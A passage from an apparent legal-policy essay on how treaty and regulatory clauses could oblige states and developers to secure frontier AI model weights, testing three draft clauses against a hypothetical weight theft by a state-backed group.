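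By analogy, a treaty that obliged each state to "ensure" the security of model weights could become stricter without an amendment. The analogy is reasonable but uncertain, because the opinion concerns the law of the sea and another court might read another treaty differently. A drafter who wants the duty to become stricter over time should say so in the text.

The opinion also helps with the problem that some states cannot buy the newest chips and others have few security specialists. ITLOS held that the general responsibilities apply equally to developed and developing states, because otherwise companies could look for a sponsor "of convenience" with weaker rules. However, states apply the precautionary approach, the duty to act on plausible but uncertain risks, "according to their capabilities". This duty therefore depends on the knowledge and technology actually available to each state.

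For weights, it is better to set the same duty for every country, because a thief needs only one copy and can take it from the least protected data centre. A country that cannot obtain the necessary hardware can still comply by not hosting frontier weights. That would be a lot to ask without offering something in return, such as guaranteed remote access to models hosted in other countries.

### One theft under three drafts

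Suppose a developer meets every requirement in the authorities' June 2027 security guidance. In February 2028 researchers publish a way to bypass the chip feature that isolates the weights while the model runs. In April a supplier starts selling a tested fix for €30 million a year, and two of the developer's five competitors install it. The developer decides to wait for the next guidance and changes nothing.

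On 10 May, a state-backed group with 100 specialists copies the weights after spending a year and €10 million on the operation. It got in through an employee's account and then used the published flaw. The new guidance, which requires the fix, appears in June.

| Draft | What the developer must do | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open clause | Take appropriate measures, taking into account the state of the art, cost and risk | Probably a breach | Nobody knows the answer until a court decides |
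| Yearly guidance | Apply the current guidance, which counts as compliance | No breach | The developer may ignore a known flaw until the next edition |
| Named attacker | Pass an independent test against 100 specialists with a year and €10 million, retest after a serious new attack becomes public, and keep the weights offline until it passes | Breach, even before the theft | The test is slow and expensive, and governments may grant exemptions |

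Under the open clause, the 2027 guidance is only evidence. The developer can point out that the fix had been on sale for barely a month and that most of its competitors had not installed it either. But the developer had known about the flaw since February and could at least have restricted access to the affected machines.

The argument about cost depends on whose losses count. In the earlier figures, a theft costs the developer €500 million and everyone else €50 billion. If the fix lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points, it saves the developer €10 million a year, a third of the price, but prevents about €1 billion of expected harm to others. A court should count that harm, because the clause is meant to protect the public, but the draft does not require this. The court might also rule years later, with judges who have never seen how other developers protect their weights.

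Under the yearly guidance, the developer clearly complied, which is a bad result because it knew that an important protection no longer worked. An emergency power like the 30-day rule would have let the authority order the fix in April, but the result would then have depended on how quickly officials acted. Detailed guidance can also lead all developers to use the same defences, so a group that defeats one developer's protection may be able to use the same method against the others.

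Under the third draft, the developer was already in breach before the theft, because it neither retested its protection nor took the weights offline after the flaw became public. It could not defend itself by arguing that the fix was too expensive. If the group had used a flaw that nobody knew about, a developer that had passed its latest test would have complied. The size of the group does not matter here either, which makes the clause easier to apply because victims rarely learn how many people took part in an attack.

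This draft is the most likely to prevent the theft, but also the hardest to apply. A test that matched the named attacker would take a year and cost €10 million. After a serious new flaw, a developer might have to keep its best model offline for months while foreign competitors kept theirs running. Its customers would complain, and its government would have the same reasons as Italy had in Taranto to make an exception.
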